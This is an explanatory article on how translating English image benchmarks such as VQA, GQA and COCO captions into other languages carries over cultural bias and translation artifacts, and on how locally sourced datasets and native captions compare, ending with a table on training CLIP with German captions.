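# Cultural bias in machine-translated image benchmarks, and how locally sourced data tries to avoid it

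## What translated image benchmarks are and why they are made

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which researchers use to score AI systems and compare them. Most of the widely used benchmarks for vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text, are in English. A developer who wants to know how well a model works in Korean or Romanian has to find a test in that language or make one. The quickest way to make one is to translate the text of an English test and keep the same pictures. The result is a translated benchmark, and the English original is its source dataset.

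Much of this material tests either visual question answering or image captioning. In visual question answering (VQA), the model receives a picture and a written question about it, and must answer the question. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a pizza with the question "How many slices of pizza are there?" The answer is a number, so it is easy to mark. In image captioning, the model receives only the picture and must describe it, and a program compares the description with one written by a person. For a street photograph, the human caption might be "A man walks his dog past a parked car."

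### The English datasets that people translate

Four English datasets turn up again and again as sources: COCO, Flickr30k, VQA and GQA.

COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, contains 328,000 photographs. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, wanted everyday scenes in which several ordinary objects appear together, and they started from a list of objects. They took candidates from an older dataset and a list of frequent words for visible things, and asked several children aged 4 to 8 to name every object they could see around them, which gave 272 candidates in all. They then voted on each one, weighing how common, useful and different from the rest it was, and dropped those for which they could not easily find 5,000 instances. These criteria, which did not include where in the world an object is common, left 91 object types.

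COCO's makers searched Flickr, a site where amateur photographers upload their work, for pairs of objects such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone tends to return portraits of a single dog. They also added five written captions to each photograph. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that these pairs of picture and text make the collection useful for models that handle language as well as images. Flickr30k is similar but smaller, with 31,783 photographs and 158,915 captions, again five to a picture, according to *PAMUK-BENCH* (Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues, 2026).

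The VQA dataset reuses COCO's photographs. Agrawal and colleagues took 204,721 of them and had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, write three questions about each. The instructions told the workers to stump a "smart robot" with a question that it "probably can not answer, but any human can easily answer". Ten other workers then answered each question. If *n* of the ten gave exactly the answer that a model gives, the model's score on that question is

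accuracy = min(*n*/3, 1)

so an answer shared by three workers earns full marks and an answer that only one worker gave earns a third. The answer key is a record of what those workers would say, and "any human" means in practice anyone whose everyday knowledge resembles theirs.

In *GQA* (2019), Drew Hudson and Christopher Manning used a program instead of people to write the questions. The program filled sentence templates with information from scene graphs, which are structured lists of the objects in a picture, their properties and their relations to one another. It generated more than 22 million questions, such as "Do you see any cats?" and "Who is wearing jeans?" The scene graphs came from Visual Genome, an annotated image collection. According to *MaXM* (2022), which presents a later multilingual VQA test, the GQA pictures that translators used are also COCO pictures. A test derived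 from any of the four datasets will therefore usually contain photographs from Flickr.

### Four ways to get a test in another language

Somebody who needs a test in Bengali, say, can go about it in four ways.

1. Translate everything. The pictures, the choice of questions and the answers stay as they were in the English test, and only the wording changes.
2. Keep the translation but change the pictures. The maker reuses the English questions, sometimes with adjustments, and attaches them to photographs from the place in question.
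3. Have local people make the test. They choose the pictures and write the questions themselves, as contributors from 30 countries did for the CVQA benchmark of Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *CVQA*. The product is a locally sourced benchmark; some papers say "native-sourced".
4. Build it from local reference material, such as encyclopedia entries, school examinations or web pages about the place. A question made from a Wikipedia article or picture is an encyclopedia-derived item.

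Translating everything takes the least work, and it is the practice against which makers of the other kinds of test usually define themselves.

### How a translation pipeline works

The early example did without machines. Pfeiffer, Geigle and colleagues (2021), in *xGQA*, took 12,578 GQA questions about 398 photographs and put them into German, Portuguese, Russian, Indonesian, Bengali, Korean and Chinese. GQA's templates produce short, simple sentences, 8.5 words on average, so the team hired university students instead of professional translators. The students were taking degrees in computer science or computational linguistics in English, and each translated into a native language. A second native speaker then spot-checked the work. The answers stayed in English, so a model that receives a question in Bengali must still return an English word. The dataset remains in use: *Centurio* (2025),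 a study of multilingual vision-language models, includes 9,666 of the questions, on 300 pictures, in its set of tests. (The remaining 98 pictures serve for training and development.)

Machines now write the first draft of the translations. PaMuk-Bench, which Gheorghe and colleagues released in November 2026, is a careful example of this method. The team started with 10,000 English captions from COCO and 200 English prompts that other researchers had written to test image generators. The target languages were Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian.

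The team started with Romanian because its members included more speakers of Romanian than of the other target languages. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted every Romanian sentence, and a human reviewer checked each one. The team then translated both the English and Romanian versions with DeepL, Google Translate and Claude, producing six drafts of each sentence in each of the other languages. When at least three of the six drafts matched word for word, the team accepted that wording without a human check, and it sent the rest to a person. The team chose a threshold of three because, in a trial with 200 French sentences, it was the lowest that reproduced the human translator's version every time.

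The vote settled only 11,695 of the 61,200 translations, or about 19%, with nearly 30% for Italian and under 10% for Hindi. People corrected or retranslated the other 49,505. To check consistency, all three Romanian reviewers handled the same 100 sentences. On average, any two of them produced identical wording only 42% of the time, but their versions scored 0.987 for similarity in meaning, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences.

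Reviewers saw a matching photograph when there was one, but could use it only for context. They were told to add nothing that the English sentence left out, and to put fidelity to the English above both correct language and fit to the picture. If an English prompt contained a deliberate spelling mistake, the translation needed a similar one. These rules were needed because PaMuk-Bench reuses human judgments about which pictures match which English sentence, and those judgments carry over only if the translated sentence means the same thing.

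Other teams leave out the human step. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues, April 2026) presents MEVBench, a set of five well-known English tests translated into French, German, Italian and Spanish. MMBench and ScienceQA are broad multiple-choice tests, AI2D has questions about diagrams, and POPE and MME have yes-or-no questions. The team translated the tests with Gemini and GPT models, choosing strong ones because it considered accuracy most important in a test. It reports human quality checks for a training dataset from the same project, but not for the translated tests.

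Model developers use translated benchmarks to rank their products. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of small models for phones and laptops. Its multilingual image scores are averages over English benchmarks that GPT-4.1-mini translated into nine languages, including Arabic and Spanish. The company's 3-billion-parameter model scored 79.81 on MMBench in English and averaged 75.84 on the translated versions, 1.51 points ahead of the next-best model in the comparison. Liquid AI also writes that further progress across languages will take "more culturally contextual and locally sourced data" for training. A benchmark translated entirely from English is poorly suited to measuring whether such data has helped.

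### Low cost and parallel questions

Translating an existing benchmark is cheaper than building a new one because the images, questions and answers already exist. A new VQA dataset that followed the original's design would need photographs, three question writers for each photograph and ten people to answer each question. Gheorghe and colleagues put the human labour for PaMuk-Bench at 640 hours for six languages, or about 47 seconds for each sentence that a person handled. MEVBench has about 115,000 items in five languages, including English, and the recurring cost of making more is that of running a language model.

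The other advantage is scientific. A translated benchmark has the same questions in two or more languages, so researchers can compare scores item by item. If the questions differ, a model that does worse in Hindi than in English may be weaker in Hindi, or the Hindi test may be harder. Gheorghe and colleagues point out that datasets with different content in each language make it hard to separate these two explanations.

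In one of their tasks, a model must find the COCO photographs that match a given sentence, and it is scored from 0 to 1 by how high the right pictures rank among the first ten. BLIP-2, a model trained mainly on English, scored 0.484 with English sentences and 0.039 on average with the translations. A version of the model CLIP with a multilingual text component fell much less, from 0.420 to 0.293. The photographs and the judgments of which ones matched were the same in every language. On xGQA, Pfeiffer and colleagues found that models trained on the task in English scored about 38 percentage points lower on average when they were given the same questions in other languages. Since only the wording differs between the versions, a gap like this must come from the models' command of the languages or from flaws in the translation.

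### Two defects, and which of them better translation can cure

Translation artifacts are traces that translation leaves in the wording, from stilted phrasing to plain errors. Lahmi and Roger (2025), in *Multilingual VLM Training*, found crude ones when they used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to translate English questions about pictures into French. The model sometimes answered a question instead of translating it. It also turned requests into labels, so that "Provide a brief description of the given image" became the French for "Brief description of the provided image". They translated 200 question-and-answer pairs into French and back into English, then graded the results by hand. Both the question and the answer were of high quality in only 40% of the pairs. This method probably makes the French translations look worse than they were, since it also counts errors made in translating back.

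Subtler translation artifacts remain after human review. English uses "doctor" for either sex, but Arabic, Hindi, Romanian and French often require a masculine or feminine form, and Gheorghe and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset reflects the translation systems' tendencies in choosing between them. Such problems become less common as translation systems improve. When Baiamonte and colleagues had a much larger model translate questions for their training data, human judges approved between 95.6% and 99.6% of them, depending on the language.

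A benchmark has a cultural bias when its pictures, questions and answers systematically rely on the everyday knowledge of one society. Most tests in this field define culture modestly, as the common knowledge that people of a place share, such as its dishes, history and landmarks. Romero and colleagues use this definition for CVQA but call it a proxy, because culture itself is hard to define. A question is culture-specific if answering it takes knowledge of a particular place or people, such as the name of a regional dish in a photograph. Otherwise it is culture-agnostic, as most mathematics questions are.

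In the VQA dataset, the expected answer to a question about what people eat or play is often an American one. Agrawal and colleagues list the 250 most frequent answers to questions about real photographs. "Baseball" occurs 10,299 times and "frisbee" 7,671 times, against 2,504 for "soccer". "Hot dog" and "fire hydrant" are on the list, but "cricket" and "rice" are not. Many answers are not specific to any culture, however. "Yes" and "no" alone make up 38% of all answers, and numbers and colours account for many more.

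Even a flawless Bengali translation of this dataset would keep the same photographs, which, judging by the answers, show baseball about four times as often as soccer and almost never show cricket. Romero and colleagues make the same complaint about multilingual VQA tests in general, saying that their makers add languages by translation and usually keep the same Western-centred pictures. Better translation cannot fix this, because translation is meant to preserve the original content. Under PaMuk-Bench's rules, for example, it would be a mistake for a reviewer to change a caption to suit local readers.

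## How the source culture survives translation

One photograph in Flickr30k, taken in a Dutch shopping street, shows the back of a street organ, a mechanical organ on wheels that plays music in public. The American workers who captioned the photograph did not recognise the organ. One wrote of "a yellow truck", another of "a strange looking wood trailer" and a third of "an unusual looking vehicle". Even a flawless Dutch translation of these captions would puzzle a Dutch reader. When Dutch workers captioned the same photograph from scratch, all of them called the object a street organ.

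The example comes from *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), in which van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen compared English, German and Dutch captions written separately for the same pictures. A translator inherits all the choices people made for the English item, including how precisely to name things.

The team took its English captions from Flickr30k and its German captions from Multi30K, which extends Flickr30k. For the Dutch captions, they hired workers in the Netherlands through Crowdflower, an online marketplace for small tasks. In 116 days, 72 people wrote 10,070 usable captions for 2,014 pictures. The team reused the template of the English and German collections, which asks for "one complete, but simple sentence", so that differences between the captions would not come from differences in the task. They then compared the captions of 1,014 pictures,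 each with five captions in each language.

### Which picture, and what people notice in it

Most pictures in benchmarks such as Flickr30k and COCO come from a few rich countries. Flickr30k includes a Dutch street organ, for example, because someone uploaded a photograph of one. Van Miltenburg and colleagues note that COCO consists mostly of photographs taken in Europe and the United States, or by people from there. They recount that Takashi Miyazaki and Nobuyuki Shimizu collected Japanese captions for some of the COCO pictures in 2016. In the pilot phase, the scenes looked exotic to the Japanese workers, who kept using words such as "foreign" and "overseas". Miyazaki and Shimizu then rewrote the instructions to forbid those words.

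That made the Japanese captions more like the English ones, but the photographs were still foreign to the workers. Someone who translates COCO's English captions into Japanese sees no sign of this in the text, because an American worker has no reason to call an American street foreign.

People's descriptions also depend on what stands out to them. In the same year, Xirong Li and colleagues collected Chinese captions for Flickr8K, a smaller dataset related to Flickr30k. For a picture of a woman taking a photograph, the English captions described her as Asian and the Chinese ones as middle-aged. Li and colleagues suggested that an Asian face is too common in China to be worth mentioning. Both descriptions may be true, but a Chinese translation of the English caption would mention a feature that the Chinese writers left out.

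People who do not recognise the main subject of a picture tend to write about something else. One photograph shows a man sitting by a pond in the Tuileries Garden in Paris, with the Luxor Obelisk and the Arc de Triomphe behind him. Three of the Dutch workers mentioned the location, and one of them named the park. None of the Americans identified the place, and one thought it was the Washington Monument. The English and German captions focus on the man's white sweatshirt or the pond. Van Miltenburg and colleagues argue that this undermines the idea that crowd workers' captions record what is relevant in a picture.

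The same habit probably affects the people who write VQA questions. Someone who sees a yellow truck in the Dutch street will ask about the truck, and translating that question won't make it about the organ.

### How specifically people name things

Another photograph shows a man in the hat and jersey of the Denver Broncos, an American football team. Two of the five American workers recognised the team, and three described the scene as "tailgating", an informal meal, often a barbecue, in the car park outside a stadium. None of the Dutch or German workers identified the team, and neither language has a word for tailgating. A translator must therefore either borrow the English word, which many readers will not know, or describe the meal and lose the connection with the match.

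Both American and European workers misidentified sports. For all seven pictures of American football, at least one Dutch worker thought the game was rugby, and for six of them at least one German worker did. For all three pictures of rugby, at least one American called it soccer or football. Everybody recognised soccer. A Dutch test translated from the English captions would therefore be reliable on American football but shaky on rugby, while one written by Dutch workers would be shaky on American football instead.

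Van Miltenburg and colleagues attribute these differences to familiarity, which allows people to be more specific but does not require it. The German workers only partly fit this explanation. Two recognised the street organ, but none named the Tuileries, although Paris is much closer to them than to the Americans.

### What was alike in all three languages

Much of what the team measured differed little or not at all between the languages. One measure was negation, as in the Dutch caption that says some children are not wearing any clothing. Writers use a negation when something they expected is missing, so negations hint at shared assumptions. The team counted 27 captions with explicit negations in English, 20 in German and 11 in Dutch, out of 5,070 in each language, and concluded that the rates are about the same. But the English count is about two and a half times the Dutch one, so it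 is safer to say that negations are rare in all three languages. Only one picture, of a man with two prosthetic legs, was described with a negation in every language.

The pattern was clearer for ethnicity. In all three languages, workers often described people who were not white with words such as "black" or "Asian". They mentioned that someone was white only to contrast that person with someone else in the picture, with five exceptions, all in English. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that writers treat the majority in their own country as the default and so don't mention its ethnicity. This would also explain the Chinese captions of the woman with the camera and the Japanese workers' descriptions of streets as "foreign".

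Workers in all three languages also guessed at things they could not see. They often assumed a woman with an infant was its mother, and in one picture English, German and Dutch workers all suggested that an older woman was the grandmother.

These similarities limit what native captions can reveal about a translation. Comparing a German translation with native German captions won't expose an English habit of marking ethnicity, because German writers share it, but the same comparison in Chinese might. The team warn that they studied three Germanic languages from the Western world and cannot generalise from them. They formed their explanations after seeing the captions, and call them hypotheses that still need experiments. They picked their examples by looking through all 1,014 pictures, so the street organ example shows that a perfect translation can fail local readers, but not how often this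 happens. Estimating that requires statistical comparisons of native and translated captions.

### What counts as correct

Suppose a developer translates the English captions of the street organ into Dutch and uses them to score a Dutch captioning model. A model that produces the Dutch for "street organ", the answer all the Dutch workers gave, will match these captions poorly, while one that produces "unusual vehicle" will match them well.

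Questions with short answers have the same problem. In the VQA dataset, if three American workers mistake a rugby match for football, "football" counts as a fully correct answer, and a translator who follows the answer key will carry the mistake into German.

Developers can build a captioning system for a new language by training it on translated English captions, which Li and colleagues found works better than translating an English system's output. Van Miltenburg and colleagues similarly conclude that such a system can learn only what the workers who wrote the English captions knew. Dutch users, they write, would "certainly not be satisfied" with a system that calls street organs unusual vehicles.

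### Writing inside the picture

Some images contain text, and translating only the question leaves that text in the original language. For example, a model asked in Vietnamese which dish on an English menu costs a certain amount has to read English to answer. It is also unclear whether the right answer is the dish's English name or a translation of it. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MTVQA*, call this "visual-textual misalignment" and argue that translation does not work for tests that depend on reading text in images.

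MTVQA uses pictures that already contain text in the language being tested. It covers Arabic, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. About half of them are photographs taken for the project in places where people speak the language, 30% come from public datasets and 20% from the web. The pictures include menus, bills, maps and shop signs.

The annotators were native speakers with a university education. Three people for each language wrote five questions about each picture. Three of the questions could be answered by reading the text directly, and two required some reasoning about it. Two other people then checked the questions and answers. One question asks which dish on a real Vietnamese menu costs 10k, and the answer is extra chicken intestines.

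The finished set has 8,794 pictures and 28,607 question-answer pairs. The test uses 2,116 of the pictures and 6,778 of the pairs. Collecting the pictures cost about $30,000, and annotating them cost about $60,000.

The best model Tang and colleagues tested, InternVL-2.5, answered 32.2% of the questions correctly, while groups of ten native speakers averaged 79.7%. Its scores ranged from 39.0% to 45.6% in French, German, Italian and Vietnamese, which use the Latin alphabet, and from 12.2% (Russian) to 33.9% (Korean) in the other five languages. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so these score levels are out of date.

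GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 67.7% on xGQA and 62.8% on MaXM, two translated multilingual tests whose questions don't require reading text in the image. It scored 22.0% on MTVQA, which tests that skill. A developer who used only the first two tests would not have learned how badly the model read text such as a Thai shop sign.

Part of the difference comes from strict marking. An answer must match the key, so reading "café" on a French menu as "cafe" counts as a failure. Under a measure that gives partial credit for nearly correct spelling, InternVL-2.5 scored 41.6. MTVQA also has different questions in each language and none in English, so it allows no comparison with English, as *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data* (2025) points out. Using local pictures solves the mismatch between question and sign, but it gives up the parallel questions that make translated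 benchmarks attractive.

Many makers of translated tests accept the mismatch. In *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, Swastik R (2026) used a machine translation system to translate 980 English mathematics and science questions into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, and left the pictures unchanged. Some of the questions come from ScienceQA, which is also part of MEVBench. A text-recognition program found English words in 43.2% of the pictures, mostly in axis titles, legends and labels. Eight models scored on average between 9.8 and 24.9 percentage points lower when the questions were in an Indian language. Swastik R notes that this is the effect of changing the question's language while the diagram stays in English. A pupil whose textbook has Tamil labels would face a different task.

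Test makers can also translate the labels inside an image. For *ImgMT*, Uramová, Petrov and colleagues (2026) collected 35,612 pairs of diagrams, maps and infographics from Wikimedia Commons, each pair showing the same drawing with labels in two languages. The pairs cover 129 languages, and the team used them to test how well models translate the text in images. Translation quality depended heavily on the source language and its writing system, so a test maker could not rely on equally good labels across languages.

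Photographs are harder still to adapt, because translating the signs on a Chicago street into Tamil creates an unrealistic scene. Prices and units are a milder version of the same problem, since a price tag in dollars stays in dollars unless someone edits the picture. JMMMU, a Japanese test partly derived from an English one, edited currencies and pictures.

### When the wording alone changes the answer

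Translation artifacts can lower scores on questions unrelated to culture. In *Translation Deserves Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied a common way of serving speakers of other languages, in which a machine translates the user's question into English and a model trained in English answers it. In one of their examples, a model shown a picture of animals answered "yes" to "Are these animals all the same species?" After the question was translated into Korean and back, it read "Do these animals all have the same type?", and the model answered "no". Another model reversed its answer when "Is the person talking on a phone?" became "Is that person talking on the phone?"

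To measure the effect, the team trained 12 models on GQA's 943,000 English training questions and tested them on xGQA's English questions, where their average accuracy was 56.91%. When the team machine-translated the same test questions into German and back into English, accuracy fell to 50.37%, although the images, the correct answers and the language of the questions had not changed. The team also used Google's system to translate xGQA's questions from seven non-English languages into English, and the models averaged 51.82% on those.

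Some of this loss must come from translation errors, which two rounds of machine translation make more likely. To see how much, two native Korean speakers examined 200 translated questions that one model got wrong even though it answered the English originals correctly. They found no translation error in 63% of them. That share probably overstates the role of harmless rewording, because the team chose only questions that a model trained on translated text got right.

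The remedy was to train the models on the kind of English they would receive in use. The team translated the training questions into German and back, and trained the models on either these versions or a mixture of them and the originals.

| Questions used in training | Accuracy on original English questions | Accuracy on questions translated into English from seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 56.91% | 51.82% |
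| English sent through German and back | 55.13% | 53.14% |
| Both | 56.52% | 53.86% |

Training on both kinds of questions recovered about two of the five points lost in translation and lowered English scores only slightly. If the models had simply failed to understand the pictures, changing the style of the training questions should not have helped.

Part of the effect may come from GQA's questions, which Park and colleagues call "human-written" but which a program assembled from templates. A model trained on nearly a million questions in a few fixed patterns is likely to do worse when the phrasing changes slightly, and a model with broader training may be less affected. The team also found signs of the problem in GPT-4V, but tested it on only 300 yes-or-no questions. It scored 60.67% on the original English versions and an average of 58.28% on versions translated into English, a small gap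 for a sample of that size.

Translation artifacts can also raise a score. In a further experiment, Park and colleagues had a model caption pictures in English, translated its captions into six languages, and compared them with captions written by native speakers. The average score on a standard measure of overlap in wording was 0.26. When they machine-translated the native captions into English and back, the average rose to 0.375, although the model's captions had not changed. Machine-translated texts share features with each other that they do not share with human writing. A benchmark with machine-translated reference captions may therefore favour systems that rely on machine translation.

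None of this is cultural bias. The questions about the animals and the telephone require no knowledge of any particular place, and the score fell even when questions were translated out of English and back. A test can contain both cultural bias and translation artifacts, so a low score in Korean could come from either or both.

Later work has found more mechanical errors than subtle ones. An automatic check in Swastik R flagged changes to numbers, notation or structure in about 24% of the questions in each Indian language. A language model reviewed 300 translations and found a major error of meaning or an omission in 19%, though native speakers have not yet confirmed this. Swastik R therefore treats the measured losses as an upper limit on how much the change of language lowers a model's performance.

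The marking also distorted the results, because it searched for the Latin letters A to D and missed option letters in Indian scripts. For one model, Aya-Vision-8B, it found no usable answer in 9.1% of the English responses and 54.3% of those in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The model lost 13.2 points more in these three languages than in the other three, but the difference shrank to between 4.1 and 6.2 points when Swastik R marked unreadable answers more leniently.

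Text-only benchmarks have similar faults. According to *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), mistranslations explain a significant portion of the wrong answers on MGSM, a multilingual set of school math problems, even though people translated the problems. In one problem, "Tuesday" became "Thursday", which made the expected answer wrong. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes a benchmark whose makers translated questions and answers separately, so the two did not fit together grammatically in languages such as Ukrainian. People had corrected only about a fifth of its machine-translated texts.

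Some test makers avoid translation for this reason. *VLM@school* (Peinl and Tischler, 2025), a test of middle-school knowledge, uses only questions written by native German speakers, and cites the finding that a translation artifact can turn a correct "yes" into a "no". Hiring local people does not guarantee native text. While collecting the Dutch captions, van Miltenburg and colleagues removed 60 participants, most of them for ungrammatical Dutch, and suspected that many had written in English and used Google Translate. One such caption read "A couple of kisses" in Dutch, apparently a translation of "A couple kisses".

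## What native and translated captions show when compared

Comparing native and translated captions statistically requires many pictures that have both, and few datasets provide them. *Image captioning in different languages* (van Miltenburg, 2024) lists caption datasets in 23 languages, but only a handful, in Chinese, German and Brazilian Portuguese, contain both translations from English and captions that native speakers wrote independently. The two kinds are not always distinct, because annotators who correct machine translations sometimes write new captions instead. Most of the evidence therefore concerns German, Chinese and Japanese captions of photographs from COCO and Flickr30k.

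### Which captions the translations resemble

Berger, Frermann and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Multilingual Study of Visual Constraints on Linguistic Selection of Descriptions*, examined how far a picture determines the way people describe it. They used nine collections of native captions in English, German, Chinese and Japanese, with about three million captions of 600,000 pictures. Their programs marked whether each caption contains a number, a negation or a passive verb, whether its main verb takes a direct object, and whether its main word is a verb ("A dog runs") or a noun ("A dog on a beach"). Native speakers checked samples and agreed with the programs more than 92% of the time. In Japanese, the programs were accurate enough only for numbers.

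To compare languages, the team calculated the share of a picture's captions that have a given property. For a picture *I*,

P(*I*) = (captions of *I* with the property) / (all captions of *I*)

Suppose a photograph of two dogs has five English captions, of which four say "two dogs" and one says "dogs playing". For numbers, P(*I*) is 4/5, or 0.8. If three of the five native German captions give the number, the German value for the same picture is 0.6. The team did this for every picture, which gave a list of values for each language, and then calculated the correlation between the lists. An invented example with four pictures:

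| Picture | P(*I*) in English | P(*I*) in German |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs on a beach | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A crowd in a street | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A sleeping cat | 0 | 0 |
| Three children on swings | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The correlation here is 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. It measures whether writers use numbers for the same pictures, not whether they use them equally often.

Two of the collections also have translations. For each picture, Multi30K has five native German captions and one professional translation of an English caption. COCO-CN, a Chinese version of part of COCO, has native captions for about 20,000 pictures and manual translations of 5,000 English captions. Berger and colleagues compared five properties in each language. In nine of the ten comparisons, the translated captions agreed more closely with the English captions than with the native German or Chinese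 captions. The difference was largest for negation, though the correlations were published only as a bar chart without exact values. They conclude that translated captions "are not representative of the target language".

This is what we would expect if translators carry over the English writers' choices. It is weaker evidence of a difference between languages, because each translation was made from an English caption of the same picture. If another American described the picture from scratch, that caption would probably also match the translation less well than the original does. The test has no baseline for how well two groups of writers agree within one language. The negation result is especially fragile in Chinese, where only about 0.02% of native captions, or one in 5,000, contain a negation.

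COCO-CN's writers saw five machine-translated English captions as suggestions for each picture, although the instructions told them to write their own. This probably made the native captions more like translations and so hid some of the difference between the two.

The five properties are also mostly grammatical. About 7.6% of the English captions had a passive verb, compared with 1.2% of the native German ones, and the main word was a verb in 41% of the English captions and 78% of the German ones. The English captions cover more pictures, which may explain part of the difference. A German test that copied these English patterns would sound odd to Germans, but it would not require knowledge of American life.

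### Where the picture decides

The same measure shows that writers in different languages often make the same choice. For numbers, Berger and colleagues found these correlations between native captions:

| Languages | Pictures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| German and English | Flickr30k | 0.87 |
| Chinese and German | Flickr30k | 0.75 |
| Chinese and English | Flickr30k | 0.72 |
| Japanese and English | COCO | 0.68 |
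| Chinese and English | COCO | 0.59 |
| Chinese and Japanese | COCO | 0.52 |

Chinese and Japanese writers agreed least, although one might expect them to agree best if shared culture were the main influence. Writers in English, Chinese and Japanese were all most likely to give a number when a picture showed animals. They also gave numbers most often when a picture contained four objects, and above four they increasingly used words like "many". Psychologists have long held that people can count no more than four objects at a glance.

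For a plain counting question, then, translation probably does little harm. Berger and colleagues looked at 46 exceptions, pictures where at least two captions in each language gave the same number but that number differed between languages. Often, writers in one language counted everybody together while writers in another split the group by sex, age or role. Under one photograph, the English caption describes a man gesturing to two women, while the Chinese one describes three people talking. Both are correct, but an answer key that records only one would penalise a model for giving the other.

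### What people mention

Captions also differ in which things they mention. Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, compared captions in seven languages from Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 pictures from many countries with native captions in 36 languages. GPT-4 translated the captions into English, and another program turned them into scene graphs like those behind GQA's questions. The team then pooled three captions for each picture, either all from one language or from three different languages.

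Pools of captions from one language contained 2.98 different objects on average, and pools from three languages contained 4.35, or 46% more. The three-language pools also contained 66% more relations between objects. On average, any two languages shared 63.1% of objects and 39.5% of relations. These figures probably understate the differences, because all the writers could read English and started from the same base caption.

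Comparing the pools is better than the nine-in-ten test because it accounts for differences between writers of the same language. However, Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, note that Crossmodal-3600 had only two writers per language. If so, at least two of the three captions in a single-language pool came from the same person, which would make those pools less varied regardless of the language.

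Berger and Ponti used the same pictures to study 31 languages. They recorded which of 25 broad categories, such as animals and furniture, appeared in each picture, then calculated the share of captions in each language that mention a category when it is present. In every language, captions often mentioned animals (69% on average), food (67%) and people (66%), and seldom mentioned bags (11%), clocks and watches (9%) or jewellery (7%). Languages differed most in how often captions mentioned the sky, plants and mountains, which are usually in the background. Languages spoken close together, or descended from a common ancestor, had slightly more similar patterns, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.26.

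Two writers are too few to characterise a language, so Berger and Ponti compared English and Japanese using COCO, which has about five captions per picture in each language. About 2,100 people wrote the Japanese captions, known as STAIR Captions. The Japanese writers mentioned clothing 2.09 times as often as the English writers, and body parts 1.51 times as often. The English writers mentioned buildings 1.42 times as often as the Japanese writers, and furniture 1.39 times as often.

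Different instructions might explain some of this. COCO told its English writers to leave out unimportant details, which could include a shirt, and STAIR's instructions had no such rule. But the instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because clothing and body parts also topped the list for Japanese in Crossmodal-3600, where all writers had the same instructions. The ratios there were even higher (3.78 and 3.52).

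In a newer comparison, *Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language*, Pirlogeanu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 photographs of places that both English and Hindi speakers had described aloud. They checked 100 common words, such as "car" and "chair". When an English speaker used one of these words, the Hindi description of the same picture contained an equivalent only 22% of the time on average, compared with 37% in the opposite direction.

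As a rough baseline, computer-generated English captions and the English speakers' descriptions matched 50% of the time in one direction and 47% in the other, so even two descriptions in the same language share only about half of these words. The comparison is not quite fair to Hindi, because the team kept only the computer-generated words that three captioning programs agreed on, and matched Hindi words using automatic speech recognition and a bilingual dictionary, both of which can miss a match.

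English speakers named baseball, golf or bowling, while Hindi speakers tended to say "game" or mention the field or the players. Hindi speakers often used "old building" for what English speakers called a castle, and often mentioned a restaurant's tables and chairs instead of calling it a restaurant. This fits van Miltenburg and colleagues' point about familiarity. A translated Hindi question whose only accepted answer is "golf" requires a word that many Hindi speakers would not have chosen.

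### Whether readers notice

Readers do not necessarily dislike translated captions. In *Assessing multilingual multimodal image description*, Frank, Elliott and Specia (2018) showed German crowd workers 100 pictures from Multi30K. For each picture, they used one translated caption and the native German caption closest to it in length. The 49 workers saw one caption at a time and rated how well it described the picture on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 1,968 ratings in total.

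Native captions received an average rating of 6.57 and translations 6.37. The difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared when Frank and colleagues controlled for sentence length and for differences between workers and between items. Longer sentences got higher ratings, and length mattered more than whether a caption was native or translated. The team concludes that, for these pictures, there was no consistent difference in quality.

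Two thirds of all ratings were 7, so the scale left little room to show a preference. The translators had also seen the pictures, unlike many benchmark translators. The workers judged only whether a sentence fits a picture, not whether they would have written it. "Two men are playing basketball" and a caption that gives the players' shirt numbers can both deserve a 7. Frank and colleagues add that English and German are close in language and culture, and that most of the pictures have a Western perspective that Americans and Germans share. They expect that more distant pairs of languages will still need new descriptions.

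Frank and colleagues had captions translated from the text alone, then asked a different professional to correct the translations while looking at the pictures. The professional changed 13.8% of the captions in one set and 6.1% in another. In one caption, the first translator had turned three children in American football uniforms into soccer players, because "football" usually becomes "Fußball" in German. Between 28% and 36% of the corrections were due to inaccurate or vague English captions.

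Translation may not always be cheaper than collecting native captions. In Multi30K, the 31,014 professional German translations cost €23,000, while the 155,070 native German captions cost $10,000, less than a tenth as much per sentence. However, strict quality control can make native captions considerably more expensive, and machine translation costs less than either native captioning or professional translation.

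### Whether it matters for training

A model can be more sensitive than a reader to differences between native and translated captions. In *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception in Training*, Buettner and Kovashka (2024) trained a multilingual version of CLIP on 9,666 Flickr30k pictures with German captions. They tested it on 10,668 other pictures, always with native German captions. The model had to find the right picture for a caption and the right caption for a picture. Its score, mean recall, averages how often the right item ranked first, in the top five and in the top ten, in both directions.

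| Captions used in training | Mean recall |
|---|---|
| None (the model as it was) | 24.5 |
| English | 26.9 |
| Machine translations into German | 33.4 |
| The same, plus paraphrases | 34.7 |
| Professional translations into German | 36.8 |
| Native German captions | 38.4 |

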